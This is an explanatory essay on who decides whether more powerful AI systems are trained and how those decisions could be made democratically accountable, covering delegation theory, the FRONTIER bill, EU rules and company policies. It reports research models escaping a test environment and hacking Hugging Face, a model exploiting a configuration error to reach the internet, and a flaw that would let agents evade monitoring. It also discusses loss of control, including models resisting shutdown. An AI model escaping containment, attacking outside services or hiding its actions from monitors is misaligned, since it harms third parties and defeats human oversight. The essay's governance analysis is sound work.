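# Democratic accountability of the bodies that decide whether AI scaling proceeds

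## Who decides today whether a more powerful AI is trained, and what accountability means

AI scaling means making artificial intelligence more capable by training each new system with more computing power, more data or more practice than the one before. A few companies do this at the frontier, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the heads of some of these companies have warned that a system beyond human ability could do catastrophic harm. People everywhere would bear that harm, but almost none of them has a say in whether the next system is trained. Democratic accountability for scaling concerns whether the people who make this decision should answer to the public, and whether they should do so through parliaments, courts, regulators or something more direct.

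Most of the vocabulary for this debate comes from older ones about central banks, nuclear safety and drug approval. In those fields, elected politicians handed hard technical decisions to specialists and then argued about how to keep some control over the specialists. With AI, private firms already make the decision, and no legislature gave it to them. Some people would leave it with the firms. Others would give it to an expert agency, elected representatives or citizens chosen by lottery, perhaps with courts reviewing whoever decides.

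### What a scaling decision is

A scaling decision is the choice of whether to train, or continue training, an AI system more capable than existing ones. It includes whether to start a large training run, whether to continue if the half-trained system behaves oddly, and whether to resume after a pause. Releasing a product is a separate decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that their systems are safe enough, defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards, and deployment as giving the system to certain users or using it for real tasks. By this definition, a company that lets its own staff use an unfinished model has deployed it, even if no customer has access.

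Most products can do little harm to outsiders before they are sold. Modern AI systems, however, act on real computers during training, long before anyone decides to sell them. Their training includes reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks, receives a score and adjusts, and the tasks often involve running code and using software tools.

An AI model can cause damage without being released. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later traced the activity to one of several research models that it had begun training in May and June and did not intend to release publicly, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Tests before release can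 also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had not captured, and that the company suspended access.

A more serious worry is that some harm could be permanent. OpenAI uses the term "loss of control" for a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a model had copied itself onto strangers' computers and resisted attempts to stop it, its developer could not recall it like a faulty car. The July incident fell well short of that, since OpenAI could still halt its models. There is good evidence that harm can occur before a model is released, but the case that harm could be irreversible rests on arguments and forecasts, about which specialists disagree widely.

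### Who can say yes or no in December 2026

| Who | Power over a training run | Binding? | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers | Start, pause or stop it | Yes, inside the company | Their board |
| US executive | No licensing power; can restrict access to finished models | Export orders bind; the accord and the review scheme do not | Congress, courts, voters |
| EU Commission | No licensing power; can act against models on the EU market | Yes, for the market | European Parliament, EU courts |
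| US states, chiefly California | None; can demand safety plans and incident reports | Yes, for reporting | State legislatures, courts, voters |

Inside the companies, committees prepare these decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the leading developers, describes a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that evaluates models and reports to the leadership and to a board committee. Anthropic planned to take high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees come from outside the company's management.

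The US government has mostly asked AI developers to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may show certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to a clause quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The accord that President Trump and six company heads signed in September is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The new Super Intelligence Force is to coordinate federal efforts, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

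The administration can impose binding restrictions on AI developers when it chooses to. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), it ordered Anthropic in June to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying. The order restricted who could use finished models but did not address the training of new ones.

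State law has gone further on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents; New York has also legislated on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). AP found several bills and drafts in Congress but no consensus on what a final law would contain.

No one outside the company has to approve a training run before it begins. If nobody makes a decision, training goes ahead.

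### What accountability requires

Companies and politicians use "accountability" loosely, for anything from openness to good behaviour. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposes a narrow meaning that an observer can check. Someone who acts (the actor) owes an explanation to someone else (the forum). The forum can question the explanation and judge the conduct, and the actor can gain or lose from the judgement.

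To be accountable, an actor must explain itself to a particular forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior, so publishing documents for the general public is not enough. The actor must also be under some obligation to explain. That obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but an actor free to say whatever it likes, or nothing, is not accountable.

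Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires at least that possibility, because without it he sees only the non-committal provision of information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include rewards, public disgrace and a forum's power to block a decision.

Bovens designed the scheme for officials who exercise public authority, mainly in the European Union. A company might object that it is a private body and already answers to shareholders and the ordinary law. The objection has some force, because his test can establish whether an accountability relation exists but not whether one should. Applying it to AI developers therefore needs a separate justification, and the usual one is that a scaling decision puts at risk people who never bought the product or the shares.

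A decision OpenAI made in autumn 2026 shows how the test works. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

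**Actor.** At OpenAI, staff advise, executives decide and a board committee oversees, so an outsider would struggle to say who made the decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can avoid this problem by holding the organisation, or its head, responsible for the whole decision, and on that basis the actor is OpenAI.

**Forum** No outside body had the job of receiving an account of the restart. The board committee can question the executives, but it belongs to the same organisation. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that assess AI safety, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The public received an announcement three weeks after the event.

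**Duty to explain.** California can require a report of a serious incident, such as a model's escape, but such a report does not explain why the company chose to start training again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable before it approves a model for continued development and internal use. However, the framework's process covers models deployed externally, and internal deployment only in some cases, so a research model that will never be sold may fall largely outside it. OpenAI can also amend the framework, provided it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days.

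The explanation step is partly complete. The October announcement described the testing and the repairs, but a full justification would also have to state how much risk remained and why that amount was acceptable.

**Questioning.** METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said that they had not verified the fixes, so they had to rely on OpenAI's word.

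METR and Redwood can publish an opinion, but nobody had the task of judging whether OpenAI was right to resume. The September accord may partly fill that gap. Its signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will choose the auditor themselves.

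**Consequences.** The board could dismiss the executives. From outside, the main risk the executives faced over the restart was bad publicity, which Bovens counts as a consequence. He notes that ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot punish anyone either, but they report to a parliament that can, an arrangement he calls "diagonal" accountability. METR and Redwood do something like an audit office's work, but they do not report to a parliament.

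OpenAI has said that it will slow or stop systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training during the summer, a larger run put on hold, and great cost and delay to its research. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality of someone's conduct, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold someone to account. OpenAI's pauses are evidence of the virtue, but the mechanism is what would matter if less careful managers took over.

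### Answering afterwards and asking beforehand

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, an actor decides first and explains later. Under authorisation, training cannot start until someone with the power to refuse has agreed. Accountability after the fact works well when mistakes are survivable, because punishment deters, people learn from inquiries, and voters can replace those responsible, but much of this fails when a mistake cannot be undone.

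Some invented figures make the difficulty plain. Suppose a company expects to gain 10 from a training run if all goes well, and sees a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that would cost the company 100 and everyone else 10,000. From its own point of view the run is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9, so it proceeds. Count the losses of everyone else and the sum becomes 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,100, or about −91. Ordinary liability closes the gap by making the company pay the other 10,000 after a disaster, and a company that expects to pay will not start. If the company could never pay so much, or if the disaster destroyed the courts that would collect, the threat is empty and the sum returns to 8.9. (Large benefits to the public could make the run worthwhile after all. The empty threat would remain.)

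A forum that holds companies to account can punish them for taking a risk without waiting for harm, as the police fine a drunk driver who has hit nobody. But the forum must know what the risk was, which depends on reporting duties, and these are thinnest for internal training. Scaling is also a series of decisions, so a company's account of one run can shape the terms of the next. Bovens makes the general point that actors adjust in anticipation of a bad verdict. OpenAI showed this kind of learning when it tightened its training rules after July. Such learning cannot help with the first run whose failure is permanent, and nobody can be sure in advance which run that is.

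The line between the two is not sharp. Bovens mentions ministers who must explain their position to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate in Brussels, and who may have to change it if the committee is unconvinced. A forum with a veto could question a developer before a training run in much the same way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. That would provide an explanation before the run, but someone would still need the authority to reject it. Asking beforehand also has drawbacks, chiefly delay and the chance of forbidding a harmless run.

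### Delegation, insulation and legitimacy

Delegation is the transfer of a decision by an elected body to an unelected one, on stated terms and with the power to take it back. Bovens describes representative democracy as a chain of such transfers, from voters to parliament, then to ministers, and then to civil servants and more or less independent agencies. Each is accountable to the one that delegated to it. Company officers who decide whether to train a more powerful AI are outside this chain. They hold the decision because nobody has taken it from them, so they have no terms to breach and no mandate that could be withdrawn.

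Insulation means protecting a decision-maker, by law or in practice, from dismissal or pressure by politicians or industry, commonly through fixed terms of office and a separate budget. An insulated decision-maker can still be accountable. A judge, for example, is very hard to remove, yet must give reasons in public, and a higher court may reverse the ruling. Whether insulation conflicts with democratic accountability depends on whom the decision-maker answers to. Bovens observed that the EU's independent agencies came under growing scrutiny from the Court of Justice, the ombudsman and the anti-fraud office, while their link to elected bodies remained very indirect. An AI regulator set up the same way might be scrupulously honest and still leave voters with little means of objecting to the amount of risk it accepted.

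*Governing in Europe* (1999), by the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, distinguishes two sources of the right to decide for others. A decision has input legitimacy if it reflects what the people want because they had a part in it. It has output legitimacy if it serves the common good effectively. An elected parliament draws mainly on input legitimacy and a central bank mainly on output legitimacy. Arguments for leaving AI to experts, whether they work for an agency or a company, appeal to output legitimacy.

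Claims to legitimacy based on good results are hard to support for AI scaling. A central bank earns trust over years, as the public compares its forecasts with actual prices, and it has time to correct its policy after a bad year. An AI developer's record covers only systems weaker than the one it proposes to train, and the increase in capability that makes the new run worth doing also makes that record a poorer guide. Experts must therefore ask for trust largely on the basis of a prediction. Input legitimacy, which comes from public participation, avoids that problem but has others. A majority can vote for a reckless run, and even a fair American election gives no vote to people in other countries who would share the harm.

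## The case for delegating the decision to expert bodies

Elected politicians cannot easily make a credible promise today to refuse something in two years' time, when refusing will be difficult. This is a stronger argument for an expert regulator of AI scaling than the one supporters often begin with, that scientists know things ministers do not, because a minister can hire scientists.

In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, defended independent agencies as a way to make policy commitments credible. He took the underlying problem from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Suppose a government announces that it will stop any training run whose risk exceeds a certain limit. Two years later, a company wants to start a run slightly over the limit. An election is near, the company employs thousands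 of people, and a foreign rival may train a similar system anyway. Refusing would immediately hurt people who would notice, while the benefit would be a disaster that does not happen, for which no voter would thank anyone. Allowing this run looks sensible, and so does allowing the next. Developers can foresee this, so they plan as though the limit did not exist.

Majone's remedy is to give the decision to people who do not face election. Even a sincere politician's promises have limited credibility, he argued, because a democratic majority holds office for only a few years and its successor can repeal whatever it enacted. An agency with its own statute and reputation is harder to reverse. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), he argued that the choice of delegate depends on the reason for delegating. Politicians who delegate to save work want an agent who shares their aims and follows instructions,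 while those who delegate to make a promise credible need someone who will keep to the policy after they themselves have stopped wanting it.

Voters may not oppose restraint on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll for that month's midterm elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. If voters want caution, the pressure to bend the rules will come mainly from companies, investors and fear of foreign rivals. There would still be a case for binding politicians, but the agency would need protection from industry at least as much as from the electorate.

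### Tucker's tests

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepts the argument about commitment but worries that it could justify delegating almost any unpopular policy. He therefore sets conditions that should hold before a legislature hands a policy to a body insulated from day-to-day politics. One is that a commitment problem exists, and scaling decisions meet this condition for the reasons Majone gives.

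Another condition is a goal that the legislature can specify and monitor. "No catastrophe" is easy to specify, but it is nearly useless for judging a regulator that has not yet had one. A careful regulator might approve only runs with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, while a careless one approves runs with a 1 in 100 chance. After ten runs, the careful regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance, so a legislature that sees no disasters can hardly tell which regulator it has. It could learn more from incidents and near misses, so this condition holds only as far as companies report them.

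Tucker also wants good reason to expect the regulator's instruments to work, and a community of outside experts who can criticise how it uses them. This condition is partly met at best. Such experts exist, but they depend on the companies for access, and OpenAI has already found failures in internal use that its tests had missed.

Society's preferences should be reasonably settled before it delegates a decision. Almost everyone would rather avoid a catastrophe, but far fewer people have a view on how much risk of one they would accept in return for faster medical research or a lead over a rival country, and those who have one disagree. Preferences are therefore not settled on the most important question, the acceptable level of risk.

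An insulated agency also should not have to make large choices about values, or about who gains and who loses, or shift political power. A body that stops a training run may decide which company leads the industry, and perhaps which country does. It may also make sick people wait longer for a drug the system would have helped find. Decisions about scaling are therefore very poorly suited to delegation unless the legislature makes those choices first.

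The last two conditions concern the society around the agency. Its legislature must be able to supervise both the agency and the policy. Congress has the powers it needs, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Society must also be able to reward the agency's officials with esteem for keeping to their mandate, since they cannot seek re-election. Central bankers have that esteem. An AI regulator might earn it, though it would have to recruit from the same small pool as companies that pay far more.

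So the scaling decision clearly meets only the commitment test. In Tucker's scheme, a policy that fails the tests stays under elected control, though an expert agency can still run it if the agency's head answers to a minister. Parts of the scaling decision would meet the tests better than the whole, because measuring what a model can do, inspecting its safeguards and enforcing a limit set by elected politicians all involve less choice between values than setting that limit.

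### Amodei's aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates American aircraft, which it certifies. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

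Amodei wants to confine the blocking power to those four areas and to add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though his essay does not describe that protection. He would not put the technical requirements into a statute. Anthropic found with its own voluntary safety policy that a rigid list can direct 95% of the compliance effort to requirements that turn out to matter little, while larger risks go unlisted. Legislatures revise laws more slowly than a company can revise its own policy. This is Majone's other logic of delegation, which is to save work, and it supports delegating methods more than delegating the decision.

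The proposal contains no power to stop training. Amodei writes about deployment and release throughout, and reserves "more aggressive" measures for when AI systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material. Yet two of his four areas, loss of control and automated research, involve dangers that can arise while a model is still inside the company, and a ban on release would do little about them.

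His own analogies partly support going further than he does. He groups cars, aeroplanes and drugs together, but American law treats them differently. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government can order recalls afterwards. An aircraft manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before a prototype may fly. A drug company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, which can forbid the trial, before it gives a new drug to a person. A half-trained model running code on real computers is closer to a prototype in flight than to a finished aircraft, so a strict reading of the aviation model would require permission before the riskier stages of training.

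The proposal also comes from a company that would have to obey it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, but it matters more for how high to set the threshold and who may become a tester than for whether testing is a good idea.

### The FRONTIER bill

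The main attempt to write delegation into American law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill would give the Department of Commerce a new Under Secretary for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers with cumulative duties.

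| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model it releases; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
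| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier |

An auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while a verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months, sending each report to Commerce and the company at the same time. If it later concluded that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that.

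Commerce would decide who may be a verifier. An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost that independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. The last ground would not apply if the verifier had spotted the fault and the developer had ignored it. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the Under Secretary is the verifier's forum and losing the licence is the consequence. The courts would have little role, because the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

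The developer would still choose its own verifier, and could look for a lenient one. Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, counts competition as an advantage, because the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government. An opinion newsletter, amuse on X, warns that there may be too few verifiers. If three firms qualify and each takes nine months to start work, the delay would have the same effect as a ban. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity, their independence and barriers to entry. The report would reveal a shortage, or verifiers too close to developers, but would not fix either problem. The first one could arrive a year after enactment, before many verifiers had done any work.

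The published framework must explain how a company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, but not how it decides whether to train it. A large developer must have a current registration to develop a frontier model, but the filing lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives Commerce no power to refuse it on safety grounds. The bill also sets no fine for a company that carries on after an adverse opinion from its verifier, although Commerce would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

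Only the emergency power could halt a training run. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a verifier that saw such a risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could take effect without warning and would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new written finding. Four congressional committees would receive each order within three days, and the courts could review final orders. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison.

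The bill therefore puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, who must show that a model is dangerous and show it again every 90 days, whereas the FAA requires an aircraft maker to show that its design is safe. This is a sensible protection against arbitrary interference in routine runs. It works poorly when nobody can yet measure a run's danger, because the Secretary would depend on evidence that the company holds or that does not exist.

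The bill would offer some protection against favouritism. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe, so officials could not use looser powers instead. The procedure would also require written findings, which critics could attack.

By Majone's standard, though, the bill supplies expertise without commitment. The Secretary, a cabinet member, appoints the Under Secretary for no fixed term and need only consult the Under Secretary before making the final decision on emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the office on which the whole licensing system depends. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds of computing power and money that bring a company under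 the law but could not lower them, so Congress would have to act if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

Since July, some lawmakers have pushed to extend the bill to cover AI development. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam sought new language on keeping models contained after the Hugging Face attack. Lau and colleagues cite a November Politico report that Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again under Democratic majorities in both chambers.

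### Inside an agency, or by certificate

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review AI models itself. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before their first release. He argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review, with a possible 30-day extension, covering cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

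That deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means an understaffed NSA would approve models by default. The plan has an advantage over FRONTIER because an adverse finding would bind before release, with no emergency needed. Its drawbacks for the decision to scale are that the review comes after training and that loss of control is not among the dangers MeriTalk lists. Secrecy is another drawback, because an intelligence agency can explain itself to cleared members of Congress but much less easily to the public.

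California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a softer approach to private verification. Under the original bill, the state attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to apply, and a certificate would have strengthened their defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. FRONTIER makes verification compulsory for the biggest companies and protects the verifier from lawsuits, but not the developer. FRONTIER is stronger on developer accountability, because SB 813 would have encouraged private safety checks partly by weakening the legal position of people the models harmed. Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes independent verification, applauded the federal bill.

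### The European model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission direct powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

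Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model on the EU market, or withdraw or recall it. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission and can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. An alert can lead the Commission to investigate, but the panel cannot order anything. The Commission holds these powers, and the European Parliament can dismiss it as a body.

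Under this form of delegation, the experts are one step removed from the decision. It does not directly cover training, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help developers comply, goes further. Signatories promise to proceed with development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. This brings the training decision within a public framework but leaves the hardest part, setting the criteria for acceptable risk, to the company.

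### Whether anyone has agreed to delegate

Tucker's condition about settled preferences is an objection to all these schemes. Delegation is legitimate because elected representatives chose it on terms that the public broadly accepts, and on AI the representatives disagree. In June, Gottheimer and two other Democratic leaders on AI rejected the draft that preceded FRONTIER, saying in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The President's executive order of the same month disclaimed any licensing power. The bill's authors now disagree about whether states may keep stricter rules. As introduced, it would override state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, while under Trahan's November summary more protective state laws would stand,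 according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

People share the aim of preventing catastrophe and disagree about the means, but this is a weak reply to the objection that public preferences are unsettled, because people who share that aim can still differ over how much delay it is worth. A better reply is that waiting for consensus is also a choice. Until Congress acts, company officers decide, and no public ever settled on that arrangement either. Unsettled preferences are therefore no reason to leave things as they are, but they are a reason to delegate on short terms, with an expiry date that forces the legislature to vote again, and to keep the agency under elected control for now. These limits weaken the commitment that Majone wanted delegation to provide.

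### Who chooses the acceptable risk

The other objection is that experts will end up making value choices and calling them standards. Robert Dahl called rule by those who claim superior knowledge of the public good "guardianship", and the FRONTIER bill shows how it could arise. A verifier must judge whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, or over what period. Two verifiers with no scientific disagreement might both estimate that a model carries a 1% chance of a disaster causing 10,000 units of harm, an expected loss of 100. One might count the benefits of the next five years, say 60, and fail the model, while the other counts benefits over fifty years, say 300, and passes it.

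Defenders of delegation point to central banking, where the British government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a similar division for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which governments set the required outcomes and licensed private regulators compete over how to achieve them. If Congress set a maximum probability of catastrophe, verifiers would only have to estimate the actual probability.

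It would be a fair answer if legislatures could state the outcome precisely, and so far none has.

The bill requires public notice and comment on Commerce's rules, which helps somewhat because the public could dispute the methods before anyone applied them. But this does not settle how much risk to accept. A numerical limit in the statute would, though experts' estimates might differ so widely that one verifier would pass what another would fail. Even if the limit were contested, voters would know whom to blame for it.

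### Legal limits on delegation

American courts restrict how much public power Congress may hand to others, particularly to private bodies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), an advocacy group challenged a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. It argued that Congress gave away too much power by telling the Federal Communications Commission to collect contributions from telecoms companies, and that the Commission did the same by relying on a private non-profit company to estimate how much it needed. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, because Congress had given the Commission an adequate guiding principle and the company only advised the Commission, which kept the decision.

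The FRONTIER bill looks fairly safe by that test. Verifiers make recommendations, and the Secretary issues any order that stops a model. The lack of any direct penalty for ignoring their advice makes verifiers weak, but also easier to defend in court. A revised bill that let a private verifier veto a training run would be much harder to defend, unless Commerce could review and overturn each refusal. Giving the veto to a government agency would avoid the problem of private power, though Congress would still have to supply the guiding principle.

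The EU's limit on delegation dates from *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, had put private-law bodies in charge of a scheme to share the cost of scrap metal among steelmakers. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because whoever holds that discretion makes the policy. The Court relaxed this limit in 2014, when it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban certain trades in emergencies, but it relied on the detailed conditions in the legislation.

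Majone regarded the *Meroni* doctrine as an obstacle to the independent agencies he thought Europe needed. Under the doctrine, an EU agency could probably halt a training run that breached a limit set in legislation, but not choose the limit itself.

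## The case for leaving the decision with company officers

Company officers already decide whether to train the next AI system, so leaving the decision with them needs no statute, new agency or court ruling on delegation. The best reason to do so is that they know more about the system than outsiders do. They can read its training logs, question the engineers and see test results as they arrive, while outsiders have to request this information and then learn to interpret it.

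The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how wide that gap is. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A regulator with a deadline for approving a training run could have the same problem.

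Officers can also act faster than a regulator. A manager can stop a run within hours, whereas an emergency order under the FRONTIER bill would need a written finding by a cabinet member, who would depend on the company for evidence. But officers have to notice the problem first. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), although its officers had better access to those agents than anyone.

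If a run goes wrong, company officers face consequences that officials do not. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. A listed company must tell investors about material risks, and a serious accident would hurt its share price, though investors would also expect growth. Such penalties suit accidents on the scale of those in 2026, but they deter much less once the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns.

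### The argument from markets

A columnist for Townhall, a conservative American website, argued after a CBS interview with Dario Amodei in November 2026 that nobody should put technological change to a vote. The columnist reasoned that voting lets people consent to those who govern them and remove them when they fail, but does not make the voters' judgement right, and an economy depends on good judgement. Fear also tends to outweigh everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. Few people other than entrepreneurs can imagine products that do not exist yet, and customers keep entrepreneurs in check by buying or refusing what they make. On this view, the public already steers AI through its purchases, even when these contradict what people say they want.

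Leaving decisions to companies and their customers works well for most products. The public never voted on the personal computer, and people who disliked it could do without one. But while customers can tell whether a chatbot writes good computer code, using it doesn't show them whether training its successor is dangerous. People who never use it share the risk but send the company no market signal. Markets also correct mistakes by letting firms fail, which helps only if everyone else survives the failure.

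The columnist accepts that government should regulate the effects of AI and that democracy belongs in deciding who holds power "and how far that power reaches". Someone who thinks a training run could cause a catastrophe can agree and conclude that the run needs public permission. The two therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous the next system is.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a more specific market check, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

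The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence. He argues that if even the best practice in the industry is inadequate, pulling rivals towards it does little to offset making them race faster. He also suspects that some job candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts staff.

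Competition creates another problem, because any one company can go ahead. Suppose five companies each consider the same dangerous kind of run, and each has a 90% chance of refusing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one proceeds. In practice the companies share methods and would often make the same mistake, which brings the 41% closer to 10%. Either way, adding careful companies does not reduce the risk and can increase it.

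### How officers used the power in 2026

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February dropped a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is coherent, since pausing alone in a close race may only hand the lead to a less careful developer. But the policy also excuses the company from pausing when competitive pressure is strongest.

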